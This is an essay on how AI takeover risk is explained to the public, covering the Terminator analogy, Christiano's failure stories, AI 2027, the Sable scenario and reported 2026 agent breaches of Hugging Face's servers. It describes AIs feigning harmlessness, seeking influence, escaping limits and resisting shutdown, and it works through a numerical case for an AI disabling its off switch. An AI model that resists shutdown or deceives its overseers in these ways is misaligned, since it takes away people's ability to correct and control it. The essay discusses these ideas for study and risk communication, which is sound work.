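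Another technique is to surround the alarming parts with ordinary detail. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Scott Alexander admires how the computer scientist Stuart Russell does this in *Human Compatible*. Russell includes all the strange ideas about superintelligence but concentrates on the present and the near future, and "somehow it all sounds normal". Alexander jokes that if aliens landed on the White House lawn, Russell could report it so calmly that readers would find it interesting and then turn to the sports page. He means this as praise, but it would be a poor result for someone who wanted those readers to act.

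Others replace the robot uprising with a gradual loss of control. Dylan Matthews did this in a Vox article called "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." He took this scenario from the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

### Christiano's alternative

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) wrote that the "stereotyped image" of AI catastrophe is a powerful, malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over humanity. He thought failure would probably look different, and told a story in two parts.

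The first part describes what Christiano calls "going out with a whimper". AI makes people much better at achieving goals that are easy to measure, while harder-to-measure goals fall behind. Reported crime, for example, is easier to measure than actual crime. An automated police force that aims to reduce complaints might begin by catching criminals and later hide its failures and suppress complaints because that works better. Companies and legislatures go wrong in similar ways. People fix the worst cases for a while, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to understand. Many of them get richer in the meantime, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

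In the second part, training produces some AI systems that seek influence. Such a system would do well in training because that is a good way to gain influence, so its developers would struggle to tell it apart from one that did what they wanted. It would make itself useful and look harmless. Then, during a war or a serious cyberattack, some automated systems might fail and set off failures in others, until the influence-seekers had more to gain from the catastrophe than from cooperating. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang". He adds that people could lose control without any visible disaster, if military leaders gave an order and their automated forces ignored it.

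The second part of the story resembles *The Terminator*, though the first part is nothing like it. Matthews took "influence" to mean persuasion. In a comment that skluug quotes, Christiano explained that he had meant it to include control of the military, and that the second part "really is more like Terminator". Matthews evidently replied under skluug's post, promising to be clearer about this and admitting that he hadn't seen the film in a while.

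Another researcher, Carl Shulman, told Christiano that his wording misled readers into thinking that no robot armies would seize control. Christiano replied that it doesn't really matter whether there is literally a robot army, because people would be in trouble anyway. He wanted to draw attention to the earlier period, when people could still do something about it. He made a similar point on the podcast AXRP (2021), saying that "the ship has sailed" once people have delegated their work to a vast number of AI systems that are collectively much more powerful than humans.

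The gradual story may therefore be a better guide to what people should do now, but it doesn't rule out machines using force later. Christiano also wrote that his expectations would look more like the "caricature" if AI improved fast enough. Someone who cites him to show that experts aren't worried about anything like Skynet leaves out much of what he wrote.

### Why Skynet attacks

skluug suggests that people who complain about Skynet's spontaneous hatred of humanity may be confusing *The Terminator* with *The Matrix*. In *The Terminator*, a soldier from the future explains that the military's new computer network "saw all people as a threat" and decided to exterminate them. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet becomes self-aware and its operators panic and try to pull the plug. It then fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. Neither explanation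 mentions hatred.

Skynet's reasoning resembles instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different final goals would have reasons to take many of the same steps. In the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky points out that an AI would want to use energy efficiently whether its goal was to make paper clips or keep the stars burning. An AI told only to bring coffee would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. It might also pretend to be friendly, just as a conman lies to get money even if he takes no pleasure in lying.

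An AI can have a reason to prevent its own shutdown almost regardless of its final goal. Suppose an AI cares only about completing a task, and would succeed 99% of the time if it kept running, but there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. If the AI leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. If it can safely disable the switch, its chance rises to 99%. The calculation is the same whether the task is bringing coffee or defending a country.

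But the result depends heavily on how capable the AI is. Suppose that an attempt to disable the switch has a 30% chance of failing, and that people permanently shut the AI down if it fails. Trying would give it a 0.7 × 0.99 chance of success, or about 69%, so it would do better to leave the switch alone. With these numbers, it should try only if its chance of disabling the switch is above 90%. A stronger AI with the same goal might therefore disable a switch that a weaker one would leave alone.

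The argument assumes that the AI pursues its task single-mindedly. An AI that also cared about obeying its operators would have to weigh that too. A post on the discussion site Tildes, *predictions of ai doom are too much like hollywood movie plots*, objects that AIs in science fiction have desires of their own, whereas current AI systems do not set their own goals. But instrumental convergence can also apply to a goal that people give an AI, such as bringing coffee.

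Yglesias defended skluug in April 2022 in *The case for Terminator analogies*, an article in his newsletter, Slow Boring. He reads the second film as a story about a system that can't achieve its goals if it is dead. That is plausible, but Skynet is an imperfect example of instrumental convergence because the films' dialogue doesn't establish what it ultimately wants. It might also value survival for its own sake. HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a clearer example. HAL turns on the crew because they discuss shutting it down, which it thinks would endanger the mission.

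The table compares the first two films with the argument that AI could take over.

| Feature | *The Terminator* and *Terminator 2* | The argument about AI | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Skynet sees people as a threat, and in the second film they try to switch it off | An AI removes people because they could interfere with its goals | Closely |
| Access to power | The military trusts Skynet with its weapons | People hand over control, or an AI gains it by deception | Fairly closely |
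| Speed | In the second film, Skynet attacks within a month of going online | Sudden in some accounts and gradual in Christiano's | Depends on the account |
| Capability | A "new order of intelligence" that does little that is clever | An AI might be far more capable than any human | Partly |
| Fairness of the fight | Survivors resist on fairly equal terms | People might have no chance to fight | Badly |
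| Robots | Humanoid killers get most of the screen time | An AI would not need a humanlike body | Badly |
| Time travel | Drives the plot | Plays no part | Not at all |

skluug accepts most of these differences but doesn't think they justify the denial. Nobody who asks whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* wants to know whether an AI will send a cyborg back in time. And if a real AI would be much cleverer than Skynet, the accurate answer is that the danger is "worse than Terminator".

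### How a denial can confuse people

According to skluug, a speaker who says that AI risk isn't like *The Terminator* and then describes machines killing everyone will leave listeners wondering if they misunderstood or if the speaker is being evasive. The Harris interview could easily have had this effect. Just after dismissing the film, Harris conceded that there is "some possible path" to armies of malicious robots. Yudkowsky had earlier used the coffee example, in which a robot resists being switched off, and Skynet fires its missiles for much the same reason.

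People who aren't worried about a takeover use the same disclaimer. In *Artificial intelligence is silly*, Walther fears that automation will leave people with nothing meaningful to do, and says that this, "and not some ludicrous Terminator scenario", should make us wary of technology. A listener couldn't tell from the disclaimer alone whether a speaker was worried about extinction or dismissing it.

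skluug suspects that most people who deny the resemblance mainly want to avoid sounding silly, and calls this reasoning "fundamentally dishonest", though not intentionally deceptive. That was too harsh. The writer later took part of it back, because whether one thing is "like" another is highly subjective, and a speaker can honestly choose to emphasise the differences.

skluug also claims that people think the plot is silly largely because it involves an AI exterminating humanity. If so, distancing is useless, because extermination is the very thing the speaker wants to warn them about. But if people are laughing at the time travel and Arnold Schwarzenegger's one-liners, a speaker can drop those and lose nothing. The Budapest students seem closer to the second case. They mostly rejected the plots of films while accepting that people might lose control of machines, although that is a long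 way from expecting extinction.

A commenter in the forum thread *Sci-Fi Author* accuses experts of condescension. The commenter says they refuse to use Skynet because it is a poor model of the real problem, then write a 5,000-word post that only insiders can follow. The commenter thinks most people would be closer to the truth with the picture of Skynet they already have.

### What the film image gets wrong

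Defenders of distancing also have a good case, because some false details in the films lead to false conclusions. If the danger came from humanoid robots, people could avoid it by not building any. In Slow Boring, Yglesias quotes a BBC article that tried to reassure readers about *The Terminator* partly by saying that today's AI systems are "a long way off being able to control a body". He calls this a red herring, since Skynet tries to wipe out humanity with nuclear missiles. He is right, but the BBC's mistake supports Piper, because the android gave people an easy reason to dismiss a danger that didn't depend on it.

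The films also show humans beating machines in combat, which might suggest that we can wait for an AI to attack and then fight back. In *Terminator 2*, the heroine tries to prevent the catastrophe by destroying the research behind Skynet. Yglesias points out that this wouldn't work in reality, because military research is spread across large organisations in rival countries. He prefers the third film in this respect, because it reveals that she only delayed Skynet.

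Thinking of Skynet can also lead people to assume there would be only one dangerous AI. The Tildes post objects that ChatGPT and its rivals run a separate instance for each customer, so if one turned against humanity, many similarly intelligent AIs could help us resist. That is a reasonable reply to Skynet, but it works less well against Christiano's story, in which many systems fail together. The films give viewers no reason to consider the important question of whether the other AIs would help us or go wrong in the same way.

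Comparing AI risk to *The Terminator* could lose an audience even when the comparison is accurate. An official or engineer with a minute to decide whether to keep listening may hear "Terminator" and assume the speaker got the idea from the film. The comparison is also wrong for many other AI risks, such as biased algorithms.

But a speaker can correct these details without denying the resemblance altogether. Yglesias does this in his subtitle, where he recommends "Skynet (not the killer androids)" as an introduction to the problem.

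### Admitting that it sounds wild

Instead of distancing AI risk from The Terminator, a speaker can admit that the claim sounds strange and then argue for it. Yglesias imagines an AI safety researcher being asked in small talk whether the work is about something like the Terminator. The researcher answers "Basically!" and then explains that nobody is worried about androids with shotguns, but that they do worry about something like a defence system deciding humanity is the real threat. When the other person says this sounds weird, the researcher agrees that it is "definitely weird" and explains why it is still a serious problem.

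skluug would have given Yglesias a more forceful answer on the podcast, saying that it "sounds fake" but is "totally real", and that the AI part of the film might "100%" happen. A listener could easily mistake this for a claim that catastrophe is certain.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes the argument at greater length. In his essays on why this could be the most important century in history, he admits that his view is "wild", then argues that the alternatives are wild too. His 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* is for readers who find the idea of an AI going to war with humanity comical.

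To make the idea more credible, Karnofsky gives an argument that doesn't depend on superintelligence. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If those copies worked together against us, they would be dangerous even if none was smarter than a person. Readers can dispute the estimate, or ask why the copies would cooperate and how they would get weapons. The argument covers only what AI systems could do if something turned them against humanity, so he also needs to argue that this might happen.

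Saying "I know this sounds crazy" is only as useful as the argument that follows, since anyone can say it before making a claim that really is crazy. Karnofsky had several essays to make his argument, whereas Piper was answering a question on a podcast.

### Whether "not" removes the image

No experiment seems to have compared a disclaimer with an admission. Communicators have only their own impressions, which conflict. Piper thought science fiction had damaged her cause. Aryeh Englander, who has often explained AI risk to newcomers, wrote that thinking of *The Terminator* didn't usually seem to make people more doubtful, and that it made the danger feel more real to them.

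Psychologists have studied whether rejecting an idea brings it to mind. In a 1987 experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, people trying not to think of a white bear thought of it more than once a minute. But a speaker who says that AI risk isn't like *The Terminator* is correcting a comparison, not asking the audience to suppress a thought.

Ruth Mayo, Yaacov Schul and Eugene Burnstein (2004) found that people handle a negation well if it has a ready opposite, so that they can remember "not tidy" as "messy". Without one, people tend to hold on to the original idea and may forget the "not". "Not like *The Terminator*" has no obvious opposite, so a speaker who uses the phrase should probably offer another picture in its place. Christiano's story does this, as does Piper's comparison with Philip Morris, though a cigarette company may not bring extinction to mind. The experiments used descriptions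 of people, however, and the findings may not apply to warnings about AI.

A denial also doesn't bring the film to mind if the audience is already thinking about it. Yglesias, for example, had just played a clip from *Terminator 2* when Piper answered him. Even when a denial does evoke the film, it may do little harm, since Young and Carpenter found that reminding people of killer-robot films made no significant difference to their overall opinion of autonomous weapons.

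Researchers could test distancing directly by giving everyone the same warning and randomly varying the opening. Some people would read that the danger is not like *The Terminator*, others that it resembles Skynet but not the androids, and others that it sounds wild but deserves a hearing. A control group would read no opening. The researchers should ask people how likely they think the danger is and what they think it consists of. If denying the resemblance to *The Terminator* left fewer people believing that an AI needs a robot body, but also fewer realising that the warning was about extinction, Piper and skluug would both have been right.

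## Tying scenarios to current AI systems and real incidents

A speaker who tells an audience to forget *The Terminator* has to give them something else to picture. One option is grounding, which means tying the steps of a scenario to existing AI systems, measurements or incidents. For example, the speaker might begin with a coding assistant that half the audience uses at work.

### Why a familiar start should help

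If a scenario starts with something familiar, the next event should seem more typical. The short scenario about an AI that takes over a power grid scored very low on typicality because nothing like it has happened. But many people have watched an AI write code, and if they have also read about AI agents breaking into a company's servers, they may not find it hard to believe that an agent could copy itself to rented computers. Real systems can also replace films as a source of ideas about AI. The Budapest students interviewed after ChatGPT came out relied less on science fiction than those interviewed earlier.

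Grounding can also give readers something to judge a scenario by besides its genre. If they read that the leading AI company will take in $35 billion in 2026, they can look up the real figure later and decide how far to trust the rest, whereas a claim like "AI will become unstoppable" gives them little to judge except how it sounds.

But an author can't tie every step of a story to current systems or real incidents. One commenter on a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, felt that every AI catastrophe scenario comes down to "AI is indistinguishable from magic, we die". The commenter thought this made sense, because an apocalypse requires technology too advanced for anyone to model. If that is right, even a story that opens with familiar technology will eventually reach a step that resembles nothing readers know.

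Dates and figures can also turn out to be wrong, which makes them useful to a fair-minded reader but lets a critic seize on one missed date and ignore everything that didn't depend on it.

### How *AI 2027* makes its story realistic

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) begins with AI assistants that can order a burrito but are so unreliable that people swap funny stories about their mistakes, then moves forward a few months at a time. The scenario uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, partly to avoid singling out a real one, and gives figures for the company's revenue, computing power and electricity use.

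Scenarios also extrapolate trends. A chart in AI 2027 shows that training took about 3 × 10²³ calculations for GPT-3, 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 4 × 10²⁷ for OpenBrain's Agent-1. The first increase is about 67-fold and the second 200-fold, so Agent-1 looks like the next point on a steep but familiar curve, and readers can easily forget that it is invented.

The authors held about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants acted out how events might unfold, and collected feedback from more than 100 people. They also published research supplements on subjects such as computing power, security and the goals an AI might have. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, complains in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that many readers missed the supplements. He thinks they turn the scenario from a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution".

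That is only partly true of the plot. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the team put its forecasts of computing power straight into the story. They wrote the forecasts of when AI would reach each milestone later, when moving the story's main events by a year would have taken a great deal of work. These later supplements influenced the spacing of some milestones, but mostly explained what the authors already thought. The plot therefore wasn't simply the output of a calculation, though a reader can still learn from the reasoning.

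To be specific, the authors also had to include things they thought unlikely. For instance, they had to choose a goal for their AI, and Lifland recalls that they gave the one they chose perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

Making a scenario sound normal can even make it less accurate. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something "super crazy" happens. An author who writes down the most likely outcome for each month will never include such an event. But over two years, the chance of at least one is:

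1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52%

So the calm version is probably wrong as a whole, even though each month of it is believable. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few strange events, although he knows that each one gives critics "more ammo". His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that superintelligence is "probably gonna look crazy" if it arrives. If he is right, an accurate forecast will sometimes sound strange.

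The events of the more pessimistic ending become harder to compare with anything real as the story goes on:

| When | What happens in *AI 2027* | What a reader can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI assistants run errands and often fail | Products they can try |
| Early 2026 | AI makes progress on algorithms 50% faster | Company surveys and a few experiments |
| Early 2027 | China steals the leading company's model | Past cases of industrial espionage |
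| During 2027 | AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence | Trends, extended far beyond the data |
| 2028–2029 | Robots build factories that make more robots | Ordinary factories, which grow much more slowly |
| 2030 | AI kills almost everyone with a bioweapon | Nothing |

AI 2027 concedes much of this. It describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as "substantially more grounded than what follows", because AI then starts to speed up its own development and extrapolating straight-line trends stops being reliable.

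### Grading the predictions

In early 2026, the authors checked their predictions for the previous year. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable quantities had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. Some of the results were:

| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
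| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The coding prediction did worst of these. Scores started at 72%, so they rose by 2.5 points when the authors had expected 13.

We can use the 65% figure to adjust the story's dates. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and its AI begins the final climb to superintelligence 21 months later, in January 2027. At 65% of the speed, that takes about 32 months, which puts the start in late 2027. In the story, the climb ends 33 months after publication, which becomes about 51 months, or mid-2029. The authors expect growth in computing power and in the number of researchers to slow down, so they shift this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

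Authors who grade their own predictions can choose how to calculate the score. These authors got 65% by averaging across categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of those concern computing power, and the authors didn't want that subject to dominate. The length of coding task that an AI can complete 80% of the time had grown slightly faster than in a typical run of their model that matched the story's dates, but only two-thirds as fast as on the graph they first published, which contained an error. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, someone defending the calculations explained that the very low score for how much AI speeds up research, 17%, came mostly from a revised estimate of how large the effect had been to begin with.

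Still, they listed their misses and published a spreadsheet that anyone can check, which is much more than most people who make predictions about AI have done. Kokotajlo had also already written a shorter scenario in 2021 that correctly predicted, among other things, sweeping controls on chip exports. He got many things wrong too, and people would probably have forgotten the scenario if it had done badly, so it is only modest evidence of his skill.

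The marks are weak evidence about the part of the story that people call science fiction, because they cover 2025, the least dramatic year in it. A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong, responding to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned "until something goes properly wrong". A good mark for revenue should make us trust the authors more about the growth of the AI industry, but only slightly more about what a superintelligence would do in 2030.

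The date in the title also caused trouble. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to surpass humans, but their median forecasts (the dates by which they thought it 50% likely) were later. Lifland told AXRP that the title helped fix people's attention on 2027 and that some were annoyed to learn it wasn't the authors' median. The authors added a clarification to the website in November 2025. By the time of the interview, Kokotajlo's median for AI that beats top human experts at nearly all mental tasks had moved from 2028 to about 2030.

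But specific claims can attract specific replies, which is one purpose of grounding a scenario. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptical reply, called *AI 2027* "way off" and predicted, among other things, that by the end of that year AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself and that "nothing particularly scary happens" beyond the hype of 2025. The AI hacking incidents of 2026 have probably made the second prediction look worse, although "particularly scary" leaves plenty of room for argument. Such replies seem to have been rarer than the *AI 2027* team hoped. The team offered prizes for alternative scenarios and, according to Kokotajlo, received about 15, most of them poor.

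### The story of Sable

In the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story in which a company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable. Sable secretly spreads beyond the company and sets off a pandemic that causes cancer. People give it more and more computing power to search for cures, until it no longer needs humans.

In *Resources for Part II*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their scenario "isn't a prediction" and warn against becoming fixated on one narrative. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they concede that it would be easy to find implausible details in any story they could tell. They say their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book.

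These warnings protect them from a critic who finds a mistake in the plot, but they also mean that nobody will be able to check the Sable story against events in 2027, so it can't gain credibility the way a dated forecast can. The warnings may not reduce the story's influence much either. In the label experiments, people who knew that a murder story was fiction still had a more negative view of psychiatric patients after reading it. Readers of the Sable story could likewise reject the cancer plague but still come to think of AI as more dangerous.

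The story does include some real technology. Galvanic makes a smaller version of its model, for example, as OpenAI did when it made o3-mini from o3. Other details are precise without being grounded. Sable thinks in vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and produces a hundred of them per second on each of 200,000 chips for 16 hours. There are 57,600 seconds in 16 hours, so the total is:

100 × 200,000 × 57,600 ≈ 1.15 trillion vectors

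The book's figure of "over 1 trillion" is correct. But the figures describe an invented machine, so checking the multiplication gives no evidence about whether anyone will build one.

A later retelling ties the same plot more closely to current AI systems. AI in Context, a video channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made a 40-minute film about the book and listed its changes in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Sable can think as a single mind spread across all those chips, and it does most of its reasoning in a form that people can't read. In the film, it reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, as current AI models do. The film-makers made these changes to show that a dangerous situation might not require a major breakthrough, not to criticise the book's realism.

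80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* also lists studies behind parts of the film, including one in which AI models resisted being shut down. A sceptical viewer can look these up, but they support only separate parts of the story, and an AI that resists shutdown in a test is still far from one that can run a pandemic.

### What reviewers thought

Before reviewing the Sable story, Alexander had worked on its best-known rival, *AI 2027*. He joined that team because he thought they had learned to write about superintelligence without sounding like "bad sci-fi". He wrote that any such story will sound like science fiction, but it should be "*The Martian* rather than *Star Wars*", so that everything seems eerily normal given the technology. He found Sable "unnecessarily dramatic" and thought each new twist gave readers another chance to decide that it sounded crazy.

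His main complaint was about the premise that Sable becomes much more capable because of a new technique that lets it use huge numbers of chips at once. He knew of nothing like it, and thought Yudkowsky and Soares should have argued for the technique if they considered it likely and left it out if they didn't. This criticism holds up even without the comparison to *Star Wars*. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that real technology sometimes advances suddenly. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they say they chose an "especially slow and comprehensible" version of events, and give the bombing of Hiroshima as an example of how suddenly the world can change.

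Alexander still recommended the book to ordinary readers. The Spectator's reviewer, who also called the story a "near-future sci-fi scenario", disagreed with Alexander about whether the book is worth reading and thought its argument was urgent but poorly developed.

Others judged the book mainly on its claims. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Kelsey Piper wrote that all that matters about such a book is whether it is correct. The title of Kraus (2025), *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, shows that his doubts concern the argument. The family doctor Mark Huntington (2026) went further in a review for a medical journal, ranking the threat alongside climate change and nuclear war and telling his fellow doctors that it was relevant to their patients. Quirk found the book uneven in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, but worth reading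 for people who had only heard others scoff at the idea.

*AI 2027* also divided its readers. The journalist Jasmine Sun, interviewing Kokotajlo for jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, told him she had seen people call it "just sci-fi". Two critics had compared it to *The Ministry for the Future*, Kim Stanley Robinson's novel about climate change. Sun also doubted many of the predictions, but she liked Robinson's novel and was glad somebody had tried the format. She thought it took courage to publish dates, since people would mock the authors for every mistake.

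Kokotajlo replied that most fiction is meant to entertain or to prove a point, whereas his team had tried to guess what would happen. That distinction is fair, but readers can't see an author's aims, and a sincere guess can be as wrong as a novel. Kokotajlo accepted that the chance of events following the scenario exactly was "extremely small".

The research seems to have persuaded some readers. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Manuel called *AI 2027* the best-researched report on a plausible scenario that he knew of, and suggested showing it to sceptics. Yoshua Bengio, in an endorsement published on the scenario's website, recommended it as a way to notice important questions, adding that "nobody has a crystal ball". Neither man was hard to persuade, since Bengio had already signed the 2023 statement on extinction and Manuel was writing for a forum where many people worry about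 AI.

### After the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face. Anthropic and then Meta reported similar breaches within weeks. Some observers say people had disabled some of the safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, according to the Associated Press story *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026).

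These incidents are a rough natural experiment on whether real events weaken the science-fiction objection. People used to know of AIs escaping their limits and attacking companies mainly from fiction, but by August the business press had reported it happening. If people call takeover scenarios science fiction because the events are unfamiliar, the objection should have become less persuasive.

The journalist Bhavdeep Kang wrote in the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, that "science fiction has a disconcerting tendency to become reality." She thought the breaches confirmed the warnings of Arthur C. Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Frank Herbert, then discussed the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

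Kang treated novelists as forecasters with a good record. But thousands of stories contain dangerous machines, and it is easy to pick out the ones that seem to fit the news. The 1992 Vernor Vinge novel she mentions doesn't fit very closely either, since its superintelligence sets out to kill or enslave people, whereas the agents in July broke into a company's computers.

In the Nation article *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) compared the first breach to spotting a cockroach in an apartment, where there is rarely only one. He wrote that an independent report on the incident "reads like science fiction", and he found the news more alarming because of the resemblance, as did Scott Detrow on NPR. Futrelle also quoted Ajeya Cotra, who helped write the report and felt that the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

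Others still held the objection. Jerry Kaplan and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade dismissed the doomsday warnings in September, weeks after the breaches, and Philip Ball was unimpressed when Coxon cited the Hugging Face incident as evidence.

The two groups mostly accept the same incidents but disagree about what follows from them. Business Today describes a similar split among contributors to MIT Technology Review. One saw no realistic way for AI to kill everyone with anything like its present abilities, while another pointed out that some developments once dismissed as speculative now look more plausible. Both could be right, since the first was talking about current AI and the second about how AI is changing.

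### Believing that agents misbehave and believing that everyone could die

The breaches could completely change a person's mind about AI agents while hardly affecting what they think about extinction. Suppose that before July a reader thought there was a 30% chance that AI agents would soon be able to break into companies on their own. The same reader thought that if they could, there was a 1% chance that AI would eventually destroy humanity. Ignoring other ways it could happen, that makes:

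0.30 × 0.01 = 0.3%

After July the reader is certain that agents can do this, so the first number becomes 100% and the total rises to 1%. The reader now thinks extinction is more than three times as likely as before, but would probably still tell a pollster it is very unlikely.

The incident might also change the second number. Cotra's remark suggests it should rise a great deal. Someone else might lower it because the agents left tens of thousands of messages that let investigators reconstruct what they had done. Cotra would not find this very reassuring, because she expects that future agents could hide their actions better.

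The first number isn't enough to settle the matter. A writer who moves straight from the breaches to human extinction ignores the second number, and so does a critic who concludes that extinction must still be fantasy because the agents attacked only a few companies.

Columnists can't tell us how the public reacted, because they aren't a random sample. Kang and Futrelle may not even have changed their own minds, since it isn't clear that either ever thought of AI takeover as mere fiction. To measure the public's reaction, we need polls in which comparable groups of people were asked the same questions before and after July 2026. Whether AI agents can act against their operators' wishes and whether AI could destroy humanity should be separate questions. With 1,000 people in each poll, a change of less than about 4 percentage points in the share who say yes could be due to chance.

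The date of the second poll matters too. Coxon resigned on 8 September, and a few days later Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. A mid-September poll would measure the combined effect of all this news. An August poll would better measure the effect of the breaches alone, because most people hadn't yet heard these new warnings about extinction.

### Making a distant risk feel close

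Someone may accept that a danger is real and still feel that it has nothing to do with them. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to change that feeling. The experiments were about science funding and attacks on satellites, so they didn't test whether anyone would find an AI catastrophe more believable.

The As-If Machine is a system of four AI agents that helps people write a story about their own lives. A participant first answers questions about their circumstances. One agent writes an opening in which an event begins to affect the participant, another predicts the consequences, and a third turns the consequences into a plot. The participant then continues the story for six or seven minutes, while the fourth agent suggests the next few words whenever they pause.

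The first experiment had 1,007 American participants. One group used the system to write about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. A second group read a story by experts about a girl whose cancer was cured, and a third used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 people, had the same design but concerned a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life.

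The table shows how much higher people scored after writing the personalised story, in standard deviations:

| Subject | Compared with | How close the issue felt | Support for policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Reading experts' story | +0.36 | +0.16 |
| Science funding | Writing about something unrelated | +0.80 | +0.10 (may be chance) |
| Satellite attacks | Reading experts' story | +0.38 | +0.54 |
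| Satellite attacks | Writing about something unrelated | +0.90 | +0.67 |

An increase of 0.36 standard deviations means the average person who wrote a personalised story felt closer to the issue than about 64% of those who read the experts' version. The effect on closeness was almost the same for both subjects, but the effect on policy support was much larger for satellites.

Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years. They didn't vary how settled people's opinions were, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible. If they are right, a personalised story about AI might change fewer minds now than it would have before a summer of heavy news coverage.

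Participants' comments show how concrete detail can backfire. In the science story, the 14-month wait ranked second both among the things they said worked and among the things they said didn't. It helped some participants picture the problem, while others thought nobody would wait so long. The most common complaint about the satellite story was that it was implausible, and one person found it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet attitudes changed most in the satellite experiment, so implausible moments don't necessarily stop a story from working.

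Some participants became so absorbed in their own troubles that they lost sight of the policy. This could be a serious problem for a story about AI. People can easily imagine losing their own jobs to a machine, which may be one reason messages about jobs did best in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues. But a person who writes about their own unemployment may not think about extinction at all.

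The researchers measured attitudes immediately afterwards, so we can't tell how long the effect lasts. They also tested the whole system at once, which leaves it unclear whether the effect came from the personal details, the opening or the act of writing. They didn't ask how likely people thought the event was, and a story might make satellites feel more important without making an attack seem more likely.

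The technique also does not depend on the danger being real. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that someone could use it to make an invented risk feel personal, and they illustrate how to set up a new story with a day when gravity stops working.
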